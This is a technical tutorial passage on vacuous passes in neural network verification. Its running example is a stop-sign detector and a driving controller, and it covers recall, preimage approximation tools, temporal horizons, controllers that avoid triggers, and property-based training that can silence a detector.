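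For one network, the group of classifiers labelled 48 of 695 counterexamples as reasonable answers and the other 647 as real mistakes. A manual check reversed 13 of the 48 and 44 of the 647, about 8 per cent of all the decisions. The corrected number of reasonable answers is 79, or 11.4 per cent, though the paper's text gives 12.86 per cent. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the classifiers save human effort but are not perfect.

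Human labels help because they do not come from another network with the same training data. People also make mistakes, as the wavy-hair labels show, so it helps to have at least two people label each image independently. In the *RBT4DNN* review, the assessors disagreed about the precondition on only 1.7 per cent of 300 images. The labellers should not see the detector's score, which could influence them. Labelling only the images on which the detector fired can reveal false alarms but not missed signs, so they also need to label images on which it did not fire.

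### Missed signs lie outside the proof

If the detector misses a stop sign, the controller may accelerate there without violating the property. The proof therefore covers only the real signs that the detector finds, and the share it finds is its recall.

Recall is zero on *R*2. On *R*3, the detector finds some signs, such as (1, 1), and misses others, such as (0.8, 0.8), which scores 0.6. If the signs are spread evenly over the square where both numbers are at least 0.8, the detector finds 62.5 per cent of them.

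A controller can pass on *R*3 and still accelerate at every genuine sign the detector misses. Let *K*6 output *a* = 0.8 − *d*(*x*), so that it accelerates exactly when the detector does not fire. *K*6 satisfies the property on any region, and its pass on *R*3 is not vacuous, because the detector fires at (1, 1), where *K*6 brakes, and *K*6 accelerates elsewhere. Yet it accelerates at 37.5 per cent of the genuine signs. A real controller could behave similarly if it had learned from the same data as the detector and failed to recognise the same signs.

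In general, if the property holds and the detector's recall on the signs in the region is *r*, the controller accelerates at no more than a fraction 1 − *r* of those signs. The actual fraction may be much lower. For example, *K*2 also passes on *R*3, but it brakes at every sign, including those the detector misses. The proof alone cannot distinguish *K*2 from *K*6, but running both on labelled signs that the detector missed would.

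Recall is more informative here than 1 − γ, the probability that Cheng and colleagues attach to a proof. When signs are rare, that probability stays high even if the detector misses them all.

The engineer should estimate recall on held-out signs that lie in the verified region and resemble those the car will meet. Overall test results can mislead, because the same detector finds most signs in *R*3 and none in *R*2. The number of signs also matters, because a detector that fires on every one of 294 randomly chosen signs could still miss about 1 sign in 100, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

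A high average can also hide poor recall in particular conditions. Mozumder and colleagues tested the requirement that a driving controller must not accelerate towards a close vehicle. When they changed the vehicle's colour to green, the controller failed on 39.7 per cent of the images, compared with 11.3 per cent for blue. A detector may similarly depend on irrelevant details, so the engineer should measure recall separately for conditions such as night, rain and partly hidden signs.

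False alarms extend the property to inputs without signs. They don't weaken a proof about the signs that the detector finds, but they can make a good controller fail, as *K*5 does on *R*2. So when the verifier returns a counterexample, someone should check whether it shows a stop sign before changing the controller.

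## Measuring how much of the region the detector covers

On the region [0, 0.8]², the two-input detector fires at exactly one point, (0.8, 0). A verifier running the detector-only check can find this point as a witness that the detector is not silent. But the property restricts the controller only at that point. A controller with *a* = 0.8 − *x*1 + *x*2 outputs 0 there and accelerates at every other input in the region, yet satisfies the property. A witness doesn't show whether the detector fires at one point or on half the region, so the engineer also needs to measure the firing set.

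### Volume, probability and labelled signs

The *volume* of the firing set is the share of the region it occupies, with every input counting equally. Its *probability* is the share of inputs that make the detector fire, with each input weighted by how often it will occur in use. The engineer can also measure the share of labelled signs in the region that make the detector fire, which is the detector's recall there.

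For the two-input detector we can work out the volume by hand. The score is a linear function for each combination of neurons that are on, so the firing set on *R*3 = [0, 1]² consists of three simple shapes:

| Neurons that are on | Score | Where the detector fires | Area | Part of that area with genuine signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2*x*1 − 1 | *x*1 at least 0.9, *x*2 between 1 − *x*1 and *x*1 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
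| First only | *x*1 + *x*2 − 1 | Triangle (0.8, 1), (1, 1), (0.9, 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second only | *x*1 − *x*2 | Triangle (0.8, 0), (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0 |

*R*3 has an area of 1, so the detector fires on 11 per cent of it. Genuine signs occupy an area of 0.04, and the detector fires on an area of 0.025 within that. On *R*2 = [0, 0.85]², only a corner of the last triangle remains, with an area of 0.00125 out of the region's 0.7225.

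| Region | Share of the region that fires | Share of genuine signs that fire | Share of the firing set that is genuine signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*1 | 0 | no signs in the region | firing set is empty |
| *R*2 | 0.17% | 0 | 0 |
| *R*3 | 11% | 62.5% | 23% |

Of the area the proof covers on *R*3, 77 per cent contains no stop signs. Whether that matters depends on how often the car meets inputs from that part. Suppose that 1 object in 100 is a real stop sign, that signs are spread evenly over their square, and that all other objects have both numbers at 0.7 or less. The detector then fires on only 0.625 per cent of objects, all of them signs.

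Volume can also make a detector look better than it is. If the redness and the octagon number of real objects never differ by more than 0.2, the detector never fires on a real object in *R*2. The firing set still fills 0.17 per cent of the region's volume, but the property is as vacuous for real objects as it is on *R*1.

### What random draws can show

The simplest way to estimate the volume is to run the detector on inputs drawn uniformly at random from the region. Each hit is also a witness that the detector can fire. A thousand draws from *R*3 should produce about 110 hits, which puts the volume between roughly 9 and 13 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

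Small firing sets are easy to miss. A single draw from *R*2 misses with probability 1 − 0.00173, so a thousand draws all miss with probability

> (1 − 0.00173)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

This test would produce no hits nearly one time in five, even though the detector can fire. About 1,730 draws would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

Even if no draw makes the detector fire, the sample puts an upper limit on the share of the region that the detector covers. If the true share is *p*, *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* misses the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the share is below 3/*n*. The limit is 0.3 per cent for a thousand draws and 0.0003 per cent for a million, but no finite number of draws brings it to zero.

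The same rule works for recorded images if they are independent draws from the conditions the car will meet. It then bounds the probability that the detector fires instead of the volume it covers. Consecutive frames from one video are not independent draws, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### Enclosing the firing set from outside and from inside

The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. The firing set is the preimage of the scores that are at least *t*, so an engineer can use general tools for computing preimages. An *outer approximation* contains the whole firing set and possibly other inputs. An *inner approximation* contains only inputs on which the detector fires, but may leave some out.

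Both come from the straight-line bounds that verifiers already compute. On *R*1 = [0, 0.7]², the CROWN bounds from the earlier search for a witness show that the score can reach 0.8 only where

> 11*x*1 − 3*x*2 ≥ 6.3

The outer approximation is a triangle next to the corner (0.7, 0) that takes up 6 per cent of *R*1, so the detector fires on at most that much of the region, and perhaps on none of it. Cutting the region at *x*2 = 0.35 brought the upper bound below the threshold in both halves. The outer approximation is then empty, which proves that the detector never fires in *R*1.

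An inner approximation needs lower bounds. When a neuron's sum *z* can be positive or negative, the line α*z* never lies above ReLU(*z*), for any slope α from 0 to 1. With both slopes at 1, the detector's score is at least

> (*x*1 + *x*2 − 1) + (*x*1 − *x*2) = 2*x*1 − 1

The detector must therefore fire wherever *x*1 is 0.9 or more. That strip covers 10 per cent of *R*3, so the detector provably covers at least that much of the region, close to the true figure of 11 per cent.

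On *R*2 the same slopes give an empty inner approximation, because *x*1 never reaches 0.9. If we set the first slope to 0 instead, the lower bound becomes *x*1 − *x*2, and the inner approximation is the entire firing set. An inner approximation may therefore be empty just because the slopes were badly chosen.

| Approximation | If it is empty | If it contains an input |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | The detector is silent | The detector fires on at most this share of the region, possibly nowhere |
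| Inner | Nothing | The detector fires on at least this share of the region |

An engineer may require the detector to fire on at least 1 per cent of the region. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) point out in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* that only an inner approximation can prove this. An outer approximation may include inputs on which the detector does not fire, so its size does not show that the detector meets the minimum.

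### Outer approximations with INVPROP

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) describes INVPROP, a method for computing an outer approximation of the preimage. It calculates how far the preimage can extend in each chosen direction and bounds it there with a flat plane. Ordinary verifiers compute the range of each neuron from the limits on the input. INVPROP also works backwards from the condition on the output, and repeats the calculation until the ranges stop shrinking.

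A simplified version of this idea settles *R*1 without any splitting. The first term of the score is at most 0.4 and the second at most 0.7. For the two to add up to 0.8, the first must be at least 0.1 and the second at least 0.4. So *x*1 + *x*2 is at least 1.1 and *x*1 − *x*2 is at least 0.4. Adding these gives 2*x*1 ≥ 1.5, so *x*1 ≥ 0.75. But *x*1 is at most 0.7 in *R*1, so no input in *R*1 can make the detector fire.

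One of the benchmarks is a detector with two inputs and two layers of 200 neurons that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In 3.8 seconds, INVPROP enclosed the familiar inputs in a single shape 4.39 times as large as the true set. Dividing the input space into four parts reduced the ratio to 1.14 and increased the time to 12 seconds. A method based on integer programming took 26 minutes to reach a ratio of 1.47 without dividing the space.

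The other preimage benchmarks concern the states from which a controlled system would hit an obstacle. For a small two-input controller followed over ten time steps, INVPROP took 18 seconds to produce an enclosure 1.46 times the true volume. An earlier method took 43 seconds, and its enclosure was about 4,000 times the true volume. INVPROP took 214 seconds on a drone controller with six inputs.

Kotha and colleagues also ran INVPROP on a YOLO object detector with 167,000 neurons, but they used it to speed up proofs that detections survive small changes to an image, not to map the inputs on which the detector fires. For inputs with many dimensions, they expect the method to work best with simple boxes and struggle with more complicated shapes.

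### Inner approximations with PREMAP and PREMAP2

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2023 method for inner approximations to outer ones as well. It starts with one set of straight-line bounds for the whole region and uses gradient ascent to choose slopes that make the inner approximation as large as possible. It then splits the part of the region where the approximation is worst and repeats the process. This produces a list of non-overlapping *polytopes*, which are shapes with flat sides. The engineer can stop it at any time and still have a valid approximation.

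For a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons that assigns vehicles to parking spaces, an exact method took about 53 minutes on average. PREMAP took 1.1 seconds to compute an inner approximation that covered about 95 per cent of the true set.

Images are much harder to cover. For a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, PREMAP searched for the altered versions of one image that the network still classifies correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, it covered the whole set in 3 seconds. At 0.09, it took six minutes to cover 75 per cent. When only the pixels in a central 4 × 4 patch could change, but to any value, it covered 43 per cent in almost nine minutes.

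Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, present a faster successor, PREMAP2. It chooses more carefully which neuron to split on, and it can handle convolutional networks, the usual type for images. They tested it on 32 × 32 colour images of German traffic signs, each with a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels that could show any pattern. The task was to find an inner approximation covering at least 90 per cent of the patterns that leave the classification unchanged. The table gives the share of harder cases, those that needed splitting, that each tool finished in ten minutes:

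| Tool | Fully connected network (three layers of 300 neurons) | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 79% | 68% |
| PREMAP | 32% | 30% |
| ProbSpec | 4% | 5% |

An engineer could similarly ask on what share of all possible stickers a stop-sign detector still fires. But the largest patch in these tests lets only 108 of the image's 3,072 numbers vary. A region that covers different road scenes lets nearly all of them vary, and these results give little reason to expect a useful inner approximation there.

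On the familiar-input detector from the INVPROP benchmark, PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to compute an inner approximation covering 90 per cent of the firing set, and 2.9 seconds for an outer approximation at most 10 per cent larger than the set. Björklund and colleagues could therefore sort inputs into those the detector certainly accepts, those it certainly rejects, and a narrow band in between. For a low-dimensional detector, this comes close to describing the whole firing set.

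### The shapes are proved but the volumes are estimates

PREMAP and PREMAP2 prove that the detector fires everywhere inside the inner approximation they return, but they only estimate its volume. Calculating the exact volume of a polytope takes a lot of computation, so both tools draw random points and count how many fall inside. PREMAP2 can add confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most test tasks with 2,000 samples. An engineer who needs a guaranteed minimum has to calculate the volume exactly, which is easy for a box, such as the strip where *x*1 is at least 0.9.

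Sampling causes a bigger problem when the detector rarely fires. PREMAP aims to cover a set share of the preimage's volume, and it also estimates that volume by sampling. If no sampled input makes the detector fire, the estimate is zero. According to the published algorithm, the tool then counts its target as met and stops immediately, even if the inner approximation is empty. With 10,000 samples and a firing set that occupies a millionth of the region, this would happen 99 per cent of the time. An empty result from PREMAP is therefore not evidence that the detector never fires, so a solver should first search for an input that makes it fire.

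### Guaranteed limits on the probability of firing

Volume treats all inputs as equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes lower and upper limits on an output's probability under a distribution the user chooses. The algorithm, which is the basis of the ProbSpec tool in the comparison above, divides the region into boxes and bounds the network's output on each one. In some boxes the detector certainly fires, in some it certainly doesn't, and the rest are undecided. The algorithm keeps splitting the undecided boxes until the limits on the probability are close enough.

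Three boxes already give useful limits on *R*3. The detector always fires when *x*1 is at least 0.9 and never fires when *x*1 is at most 0.7, but the strip in between is undecided. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of firing is between 10 and 30 per cent. Under the earlier traffic assumptions, 1 object in 100 is a sign, half of the signs have *x*1 at 0.9 or more, and all objects that aren't signs lie in the box where the detector never fires. The probability is then between 0.5 and 1 per cent, and the true value is 0.625 per cent.

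These limits hold with certainty for the chosen distribution, unlike a confidence interval from sampling. Their accuracy in practice depends on how well that distribution matches real inputs, and nobody has an exact formula for the images a car will encounter. On a version of the ACAS Xu aircraft task, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. But it did poorly on the traffic-sign patches because it splits the ranges of individual inputs.

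### Why exact counting is out of reach

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, studied how hard it is to count exactly the inputs that lead to a given output. They treat the region as a fine grid, since a computer can store only finitely many numbers. Their exact algorithm calls an ordinary verifier twice for each part of the region. For a detector, the steps would be:

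1. Ask whether the detector can fire in this part. If not, count none of its inputs.
2. Ask whether the detector can fail to fire in this part. If not, count all of its inputs.
3. If it can do both, cut the part in half and start again on each half.

For a small network with two inputs, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 gave a count of 8,951 out of 10,201 points, or 87.7 per cent. The number of verifier calls grows so fast that the method is impractical for even moderately large networks.

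They also prove that the problem is *#P-complete*. An NP problem asks whether a solution exists, and a #P problem asks how many there are. The proof uses the same link between 3SAT and neural networks that explains why finding a single witness can be hard. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input of the network, so a fast way to count those inputs would also count the formula's solutions. Counting solutions is believed to be much harder than finding one. Boetius and colleagues note that computing exact probabilities must be at least as hard as counting, which is the special case where all inputs are equally likely.

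Researchers have settled for approximations because of this difficulty. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), a paper on training networks to certify safe states, also starts from this hardness result and uses an approximate method with probabilistic guarantees.

### Accepting a small chance of error

Sampling can also produce a map of the firing set, if the engineer accepts a small chance that parts of it are wrong. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RF-ProVe. It draws 20,000 inputs, runs the network on them, and trains decision trees that cut the region into boxes. It keeps the boxes in which every sampled input gave the desired output, then tests each one on newly drawn inputs and discards it if any of them gives a different output.

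The number of fresh draws comes from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule. To be confident at level 1 − δ that at least a share *R* of a box gives the desired output, all of *n* draws must do so, where

> *n* ≥ ln δ / ln *R*

It takes 1,379 draws to be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.5 per cent of one box is correct. Making the guarantee hold for many boxes at once takes more draws. The check is worth running because it reduced the share of the mapped volume that was wrong from about 3.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent on two of the test tasks.

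Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP on controllers with few inputs, where the aim was to map the inputs that lead to a particular action:

| Task | PREMAP: coverage and time | RF-ProVe: coverage and time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75.1%, 85 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
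| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 78.7%, 656 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe was faster on every task, and its measured error was at most 0.3 per cent. That is probably accurate enough for finding out roughly where a detector fires. Any sampled input on which the detector fired also proves that it can fire, however uncertain the rest of that input's box is.

If none of the 20,000 starting inputs makes the detector fire, RF-ProVe has no boxes to keep. If the inputs that make it fire occupy only a millionth of the region, all 20,000 draws would miss them about 98 per cent of the time, and the result would look the same as for a detector that never fires.

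### Why volume misleads for images

An image with random pixel values looks like television static. Photographs of roads make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, so the volume of the set of images that make the detector fire depends almost entirely on how the detector responds to noise.

A detector with excellent recall can therefore have a tiny volume. For example, if a detector for 16 × 16 grey images fires exactly when each of the 256 pixels lies within a range covering 90 per cent of the brightness scale, its firing set occupies 0.9²⁵⁶ of pixel space, or about two parts in a trillion. The share is far smaller still for a detector that fires only on pictures resembling stop signs. A million random images would almost certainly produce no hits, just as they would for a detector that never fires.

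A detector can fire on a large volume of the input space and still be useless. For example, a stop sign detector that fires whenever the average brightness is above the midpoint covers half of pixel space, but it would fire on a bright sky and miss every stop sign photographed at dusk.

A small change to the region can also change its volume in pixel space enormously. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the digit experiment, allowing each pixel to change by 0.07 instead of 0.06 makes the region larger by tens of orders of magnitude. With 784 pixels, the factor is about 10⁵². If the firing set stayed the same, its share of the region would shrink by that factor, although the detector would recognise the same images.

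Weighting the inputs helps a little. In one experiment, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than any in the photograph, since a real patch seen by the same camera would probably be about as dark as its surroundings. This made the calculation more realistic, but brightness is only one of many ways noise differs from a photograph. Stronger weighting can also require many more uniform draws, because most of them contribute almost nothing to the estimate when nearly all the weight falls on a few inputs.

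Marzari and colleagues did not test on image datasets, partly because they consider preimages in pixel space less meaningful for safety. For a camera-based detector, recall on labelled signs is a better measure, and recorded driving images show how often the detector fires in ordinary traffic. Volume is most useful when the detector has a few inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed, or when the region covers small changes to one photograph and the question is how many of those changes leave the detector still firing.

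## Checking properties that unfold over time

A stop-sign requirement often includes a time limit, such as "whenever the detector fires, the car brakes within one second". A single image can't show whether the car meets this requirement. The engineer needs a *trace*, a record of how the scene, the detector's score and the car's speed change during a drive. The trace also depends on the controller, because its steering and braking determine what the camera captures next.

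Temporal logic gives exact meanings to the everyday words in such requirements. "Always from 0 to 10 seconds" means that a condition holds at every moment in that period. "Within 1 second" means that it holds at least once between now and one second from now. If *H* is the *horizon*, the length of the drive that the analysis covers, the requirement becomes:

> always from 0 to *H* − 1 seconds: if the detector fires, then within 1 second the car brakes

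The rule applies only to firings up to one second before the horizon, so that the analysis covers the full response to each one. The requirement holds vacuously if the detector never fires between 0 and *H* − 1 seconds.

When a property unfolds over time, the engineer has to keep the controller in the analysis because it affects which images the detector receives. The engineer removes only the condition about braking. For a property about single images, the engineer could check the detector alone.

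### A horizon that ends too early

Suppose a car starts 50 m from a stop sign and drives towards it at 10 m/s, and the detector fires at any distance up to 15 m. In a 3-second analysis, the car covers 30 m and ends 20 m from the sign. The detector never fires, so the requirement passes even if the car cannot brake.

The car takes 3.5 seconds to cover the 35 m before the detector fires. It then has one second to brake, so the horizon must be at least 4.5 seconds. A 4-second analysis would include the firing but end before the deadline. If the rule applied up to the horizon, a tool could report a violation for a car that would have braked at 4.3 seconds.

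The required horizon also depends on the starting conditions. If cars start 40 to 60 m away at 8 to 12 m/s, the detector first fires after 2.1 to 5.6 seconds. A 4.5-second analysis therefore tests some of these cars and passes others vacuously. Testing them all requires a horizon of about 6.6 seconds.

Horizons this short are common. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests a verifier on twelve standard tasks in which a neural network controls a moving system. The horizons range from 1 to 40 seconds, and seven are 5 seconds or less. None of these tasks involves a detector, but an engineer who added one would have to check that it could fire in the time available.

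### Checking each run for a missing trigger

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a method for finding vacuous passes in individual runs. For each "if-then" in a requirement, they write a formula, called an *antecedent failure mutation*, stating that the "if" part never becomes true during the *effective interval*, the time when it could affect the result. A run that satisfies this formula is vacuous.

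For the example car with a 4.5-second horizon, the effective interval runs from 0 to 3.5 seconds, and the new formula is:

> always from 0 to 3.5 seconds: the detector does not fire

The interval matters because the detector can fire too late to count. If the car starts 60 m away, the detector fires at 4.5 seconds. With a 5-second horizon, the rule covers only the first 4 seconds, so the run is vacuous even though the detector fires during it.

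When one timed condition is nested inside another, their start times add together, and so do their end times. For example, a requirement might be "at every time from 0 to 10 seconds, if the detector fires, then at every time from 2 to 5 seconds later, if the road is clear, the car moves off within 2 seconds". Whether the road is clear can then affect the result from 0 + 2 = 2 seconds to 10 + 5 = 15 seconds.

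The method can miss a vacuous pass in such a nested requirement. Suppose the road is clear only at 3 seconds and the detector fires only at 9 seconds. Each condition holds at some point in its own effective interval, so neither formula flags the run. But after the detector fires at 9 seconds, only a clear road between 11 and 14 seconds would count, so the run never tests whether the car moves off. To catch this, the engineer should look for a run in which the detector fires and the road is clear 2 to 5 seconds later.

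Dokhanchi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. They used S-TaLiRo, a program that searches for inputs that make a system violate its requirements, and then counted the vacuous runs:

| Requirement | Vacuous runs |
|---|---|
| No shift from gear 2 to gear 1 and back to 2 in less than 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into gear 1, no shift out of it for 2.5 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 |
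| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500 rpm, road speed does not exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | 97 of 307 |
| Road speed reaches 80 within 10 seconds, and engine speed stays at or below 4,500 rpm from then on | 1,996 of 2,000 |

Only 11 of the 2,000 runs contained the gear change that the first requirement is about. Reporting just the total would greatly overstate the evidence, so an engineer should also report how many runs were not vacuous.

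The figure for the last requirement may be too low. The English version uses "and", but the formula in the paper is "at some moment in the first 10 seconds, *if* road speed is at least 80, *then* engine speed stays at or below 4,500 rpm". If the car starts below 80, the "if" part is false at the first moment, which makes the whole formula true. The four runs that reached 80 would then also pass whatever the engine speed.

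It is easy to write "at some moment, if A then B" when the intended property is "at some moment, A and B". Dokhanchi and colleagues describe a person with a background in formal logic who had to write a formula for the requirement that a car's speed exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay above it for 20 seconds. The person used "if" instead of "and", which made the formula true of every possible drive.

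They also examined 87 formulas from a study in which people from a university and from industry used a graphical tool to translate English requirements into formulas. Their program found faults in 19 of them without examining any system. Five were impossible to satisfy or always true, nine had a redundant part, and five had a part that made no difference. The stop-sign requirement would pass all these checks, because its formula is sound and the fault appears only when a particular car never makes the detector fire.

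### Asking whether any run can reach the trigger

A model checker can determine whether the detector ever fires in a model with a limited number of states, whereas simulated runs alone can't prove that it never does. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents MELA, a program that builds such models from recorded runs. MELA sorts numerical readings into ranges such as "low", "medium" and "high", then merges similar situations to form a compact state machine.

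When an "if-then" requirement passes, MELA uses the model checker to search this state machine for a path that satisfies the "if" part. If no such path exists, MELA reports the pass as vacuous.

One case study was a commercial system that detects attacks on computer networks. It has five warning levels, from "safe" to "alert". The researchers learned nine models of the system and ran 18 requirement checks on each of the five they kept. In each of these five models, nine of the 18 checks passed vacuously. One requirement was that the system should step down from "alert" when an attack stops. None of the five models contained normal traffic during an alert, so this requirement passed vacuously at every traffic level, which is no evidence that the system recovers from an alert.

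Ayoughi and colleagues give two possible explanations for a vacuous result. The simulator may never have produced the situation the property describes, in which case the engineer should extend the simulator. Or the system itself may prevent the situation. For example, none of the five models contained a heavy attack while the system was in its "safe" state. A domain expert explained that attacks usually start with little traffic and build up, so the system has already left "safe" by the time the traffic is heavy.

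A learned model may lack a path to the trigger because nobody recorded the right drive. It may also contain a path that the real system cannot follow, because merging situations can join parts of different runs. For a car, the engineer should therefore use the simulator to replay any path that makes the detector fire.

### Proving silence with reachable sets

Some verifiers work directly with a neural controller and the equations of motion. At each time step, they calculate an outer approximation of the set of states the system could be in. If the detector doesn't fire on any state in these sets, it can't fire within the time horizon. If it does fire on some state in them, the result is inconclusive, because the system might never reach that state.

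Suppose cars start 47 to 53 m from the sign, and each drives 0.5 m/s faster for every metre further back it starts. The car that starts at 50 m drives at 10 m/s, so the speeds range from 8.5 to 11.5 m/s. After 3 seconds, every car is between 18.5 and 21.5 m from the sign, and the detector has not fired. A verifier that stores distance and speed as separate ranges loses the link between them, so it has to allow for a car that starts at 47 m and drives at 11.5 m/s. No such car exists, but it would be 12.5 m from the sign after 3 seconds, so the verifier finds that the detector might fire.

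Akinwande and colleagues' verifier, CLIPPER, stores separate ranges by default. When a proof fails, it can switch to a slower method that tracks how later states depend on the starting state. CLIPPER reports either "verified" or "inconclusive".

To check a detector with this kind of tool, an engineer can treat every state on which the detector fires as forbidden. A result of "verified" then means that the detector does not fire. To show that it can fire, the engineer needs a simulated run that reaches a forbidden state. Akinwande and colleagues use simulated runs in the same way to show that some of the benchmark requirements are false.

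The analysis should use time steps that match the camera's frame rate. With one-second steps, the example car is 20 m from the sign at one step and 10 m at the next. A detector that fires only between 15 and 12 m would appear never to fire, although a real camera would take many pictures in that stretch.

For a camera-based detector, the verifier also needs a model of what the camera sees. Akinwande and colleagues describe an emergency-braking system in which a neural network generates the image from the distance to an obstacle. An earlier analysis of that system divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and simulations and proofs together left 3,868 of them undecided. An engineer checking a detector this way should expect undecided cases too. Any proof would apply only to the generated images.

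### When the controller keeps the detector silent

A longer horizon doesn't help if the controller's own actions prevent the detector from firing. A car might turn its camera away from the sign, or stop 20 m before it and stay there. In either case, the car satisfies the requirement over any horizon.

Researchers who generate controllers automatically from specifications have seen this happen. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a system that must grant every request at the next step, as long as requests keep coming and nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything meets this specification, because after the first request its users must either stop asking or repeat the request, and either breaks an assumption.

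*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports a similar problem in a real machine. A controller generated from an early version of one specification sometimes stopped the forklift permanently, because the controller could make the specification's assumptions about the forklift's surroundings false. The engineers found the cause by inspecting the controller's 80 states by hand, but later controllers were too large for this. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), Ehlers and Raman offer a tool that finds the situations where a controller can succeed only by breaking the assumptions. They note that this is sometimes acceptable, for instance after an input that could never occur in practice.

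*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) distinguishes between a trigger that never fires because the environment prevents it and one that never fires because of the controller's choices. One experiment uses FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a player must reach a goal without falling into holes. An added rule says that a player who steps on an "activation" square must later visit a "reset" square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, but only one crosses the activation square. A player who takes the other route satisfies the rule without having to visit the reset square.

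To measure this, Bacchiani calculates the share of a controller's successful runs in which the reset made no difference. The *environmental floor* is the lowest share that any sufficiently successful controller could have. In FrozenLake the floor is zero, so the game does not force controllers to avoid the activation square. Even so, of 50 controllers rewarded in training only for meeting the specification, 44 made the reset irrelevant more often than comparable controllers did.

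In a second game, Taxi, every trained controller avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit. Bacchiani attributes this to the game rather than the training method. But the controllers may all take the same detour, so the fact that they avoid the situation does not prove that it is unreachable.

An engineer can apply the same idea to a silent stop-sign detector:

1. Repeat the runs with a simple reference controller that drives straight ahead at a steady speed with the camera facing forwards. If the detector now fires, the original controller's actions were keeping it silent.
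2. If it still doesn't fire, search over all the steering, braking and camera movements that the car allows. A proof that none of them makes the detector fire rules out the controller as the cause.
3. Start some runs with the car already within 15 m of the sign and the camera facing it. This forces the trigger and shows how the controller responds. Bacchiani recommends adding such scenarios before deployment.

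A simulator also records the true distance to the sign, so the engineer can write a second requirement that does not depend on the detector: "whenever the car is within 15 m of the sign, it brakes within one second". A third requirement, that the car reaches the sign, catches a car that stops too early. Over a 7-second horizon, three controllers for the example car give these results:

| Controller | Does the detector fire? | Requirement using the detector | Requirement using the true distance | Does the car reach the sign? |
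|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 seconds and stops at the sign | Yes | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| Turns the camera away and never brakes | No | Holds vacuously | Fails | Yes |
| Stops 20 m before the sign and stays there | No | Holds vacuously | Holds vacuously | No |

All three pass the original requirement. Checking the true distance catches the car that drives past the sign with its camera turned away, but not the car that stops early, which is safe near the sign but useless as transport. These tests are for a fixed detector. If developers train the detector and controller together, training can also stop the detector from firing by changing its weights.

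## How training on the property can silence the detector

If a controller fails verification, engineers often retrain it with the property as one of the training goals. If this retraining can also change the detector, it may make the property true by lowering the detector's score until the detector no longer fires. Xie and colleagues did not train their networks on the property, but researchers who trained other networks this way have seen the detector stop firing.

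### Turning the property into a loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that usually measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. To train on a property as well, the engineer adds a second loss that measures how badly the network violates it. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, minimise this total for each training input:

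> label loss + λ × (highest property loss among nearby inputs)

The number λ sets how much the property counts. A gradient search looks for the nearby input with the highest property loss, and training then changes the weights to reduce the loss at that input.

A *differentiable logic* is a set of rules for translating logical formulas into losses. The specification language Vehicle uses one to compile a specification into a training loss, and it compiles the same specification into queries for a verifier. An engineer can then alternate between training and verification until the property holds (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, *Vehicle*).

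For the stop-sign property, let *p* be the detector's score, from 0 to 1. Let *q* be the degree to which the consequent holds, from 0 when the controller accelerates hard to 1 when it does not accelerate. A common choice of loss is:

> *p*(1 − *q*)

This is high only when the detector's score is high and the controller accelerates. It is zero when *q* is 1, which is what the engineer wants. But it is also zero when *p* is 0, whatever the controller does.

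### Why the detector's score falls first

Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its slope, meaning the gradient of the loss in that quantity. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, work out the slopes for this loss and several others. Here the slope in *p* is 1 − *q*, and the slope in *q* is −*p*. Suppose *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05 on some image:

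> slope in *p*: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95
>
> slope in *q*: −0.3

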